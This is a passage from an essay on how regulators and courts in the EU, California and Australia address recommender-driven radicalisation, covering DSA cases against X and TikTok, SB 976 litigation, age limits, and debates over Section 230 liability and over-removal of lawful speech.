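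In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million for misleading blue check marks, an inadequate record of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The fine had little to do with ranking, but access to data matters for radicalisation because outsiders need it to test what a recommender does. In January 2026 the Commission extended a separate investigation of X to cover how the company had assessed the risks of its recommender systems, including its switch to one based on Grok, X's AI model.

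In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law. It cited infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok had not properly assessed their effects on users' well-being. TikTok disputed the finding, which is not a final ruling and gives the company a chance to respond. The case covers both the design features challenged in the American addiction lawsuits and the ranking of content, and the Commission can bring it without identifying an injured user.

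### California and Australia

California's SB 976, signed in September 2024, restricts ranking more directly by prohibiting platforms from giving children an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Broadly, this is a feed that selects or orders posts using information about the user or the user's device. Children can still search for material and follow accounts. The law also restricts notifications at night and during school hours. Platforms now have to act only when they know a user is a child, but from January 2027 they will have to take reasonable steps to determine which users are children.

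The industry group NetChoice challenged the law under the First Amendment. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to block most of it, partly because whether a personalised feed expresses anything depends on how that feed works. The Supreme Court had left that question open in *Moody*. The Ninth Circuit did block a requirement to hide like counts on posts by default. Individual companies can still argue, with evidence about their own algorithms, that the rule on feeds violates their rights.

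SB 976 applies equally to videos about gardening and white supremacy, which makes it easier to defend against the accusation that the state is suppressing particular opinions. It also makes the law a blunt way to prevent radicalisation, because useful recommendations are restricted along with dangerous ones. The law also stops protecting people when they turn 18.

Australia has gone further on age by requiring large social media platforms, since 10 December 2025, to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from holding accounts. The eSafety Commissioner enforces the rule, which carries fines of up to A$49.5 million. The rule does not address the extreme content that recommenders show to adults, and children can still watch some public videos without logging in.

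The Australian government announced in November 2024 that it planned a "digital duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. This would be closer to the European approach and could protect adults as well as children. Regulators would still have to decide which changes to a ranking system count as reasonable.

### Free speech and over-removal

The main objection to liability is that it would lead companies to hide lawful speech. Suppose a hypothetical platform earns one cent from showing each of a million borderline posts, and one of them leads to a $6 million verdict. The platform gains $10,000 and loses $6 million. If it can't tell in advance which post is dangerous, hiding all of them is the cheapest policy, even though the other 999,999 are harmless.

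The Appellate Division predicted that allowing the Buffalo claims would lead to "the end of the Internet as we know it", because companies would have to give up ranking and turn their services into message boards. It also cited an argument that Section 230 particularly helps people from marginalised groups, whose posts a company might remove first to avoid liability. The majority wanted such cases dismissed early because even a company that expected to win might settle or censor posts to avoid years of legal fees.

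The prediction is too broad if it covers every legal claim about platform design, because a company can stop sending notifications at 2 a.m. without removing a post or abandoning ranking. It is more plausible for claims about recommendations themselves, especially if juries could decide afterwards that a platform should have ranked a lawful political video lower.

Opponents of liability reject this distinction between features and content. TechFreedom's *Section 230 Protects Platforms from Liability for Recommendation Algorithms* argues that autoplay and infinite scroll are editorial decisions because they determine how a platform displays users' material. It warns that a website could otherwise lose its immunity "for becoming too effective" at publishing. But a newspaper doesn't usually keep putting new pages in front of a reader who is trying to stop. A feature that would work the same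 way with any content seems to have a weak claim to the protection given to editorial judgement.

EPIC, an American privacy group, replies that courts have never protected everything publishers do. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, the Ninth Circuit let a woman's claim proceed after Yahoo allegedly promised to remove harmful posts about her and then didn't. Removing posts is an ordinary part of publishing, but Yahoo could have avoided liability by not making the promise. EPIC's test is whether a legal duty would force a company into the "moderator's dilemma" of either removing too much or ceasing to moderate. A duty to provide parental controls would pass this test easily, but a duty never to recommend radicalising videos probably would not.

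The article *Shoot the Messenger* similarly argues that companies have stretched Section 230 beyond its original purpose by using it to protect recommendation algorithms. Congress did pass the law well before personalised feeds existed. But a statute can cover inventions that its drafters did not foresee, and Prodigy's problem in 1995 was that it had exercised some control over what people saw.

The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes a brief that took a middle position, in which platforms would keep their immunity for amplifying users' content but not for harmful design decisions. This would protect political speech better than the approach in *Anderson*. But it would give little help to victims of radicalisation who were harmed by recommendations, because platforms would still be immune for those.

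European regulation reduces the danger of a huge verdict over a single post, but it could also encourage platforms to remove too much. The term "systemic risk" in the Digital Services Act is vague and the fines are large, so a company may find it easier to demote every heated argument about immigration than to explain why it left some up. The Act provides some protection against this by requiring platforms to count damage to freedom of expression among the risks they assess, give users reasons for removing or demoting their posts, and let them complain. It also bars governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything users post.

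These safeguards are weaker for ranking than for removal. A user who is notified that a post has been demoted can challenge the demotion, but a change to the ranking weights might shrink the audiences of thousands of users without any decision about a particular post. Those users would have little to appeal against and would probably not know about the change.

Rules about process and user choice carry less risk of censorship than rules about which opinions to demote, because the regulator does not have to decide which political videos are too extreme. It can require a company to test its ranking, give researchers data and let people keep a feed that is not based on profiling. However, these rules protect users less, because a company could comply fully and still recommend extremist videos to the people most receptive to them, many of whom would not want to change their feed.
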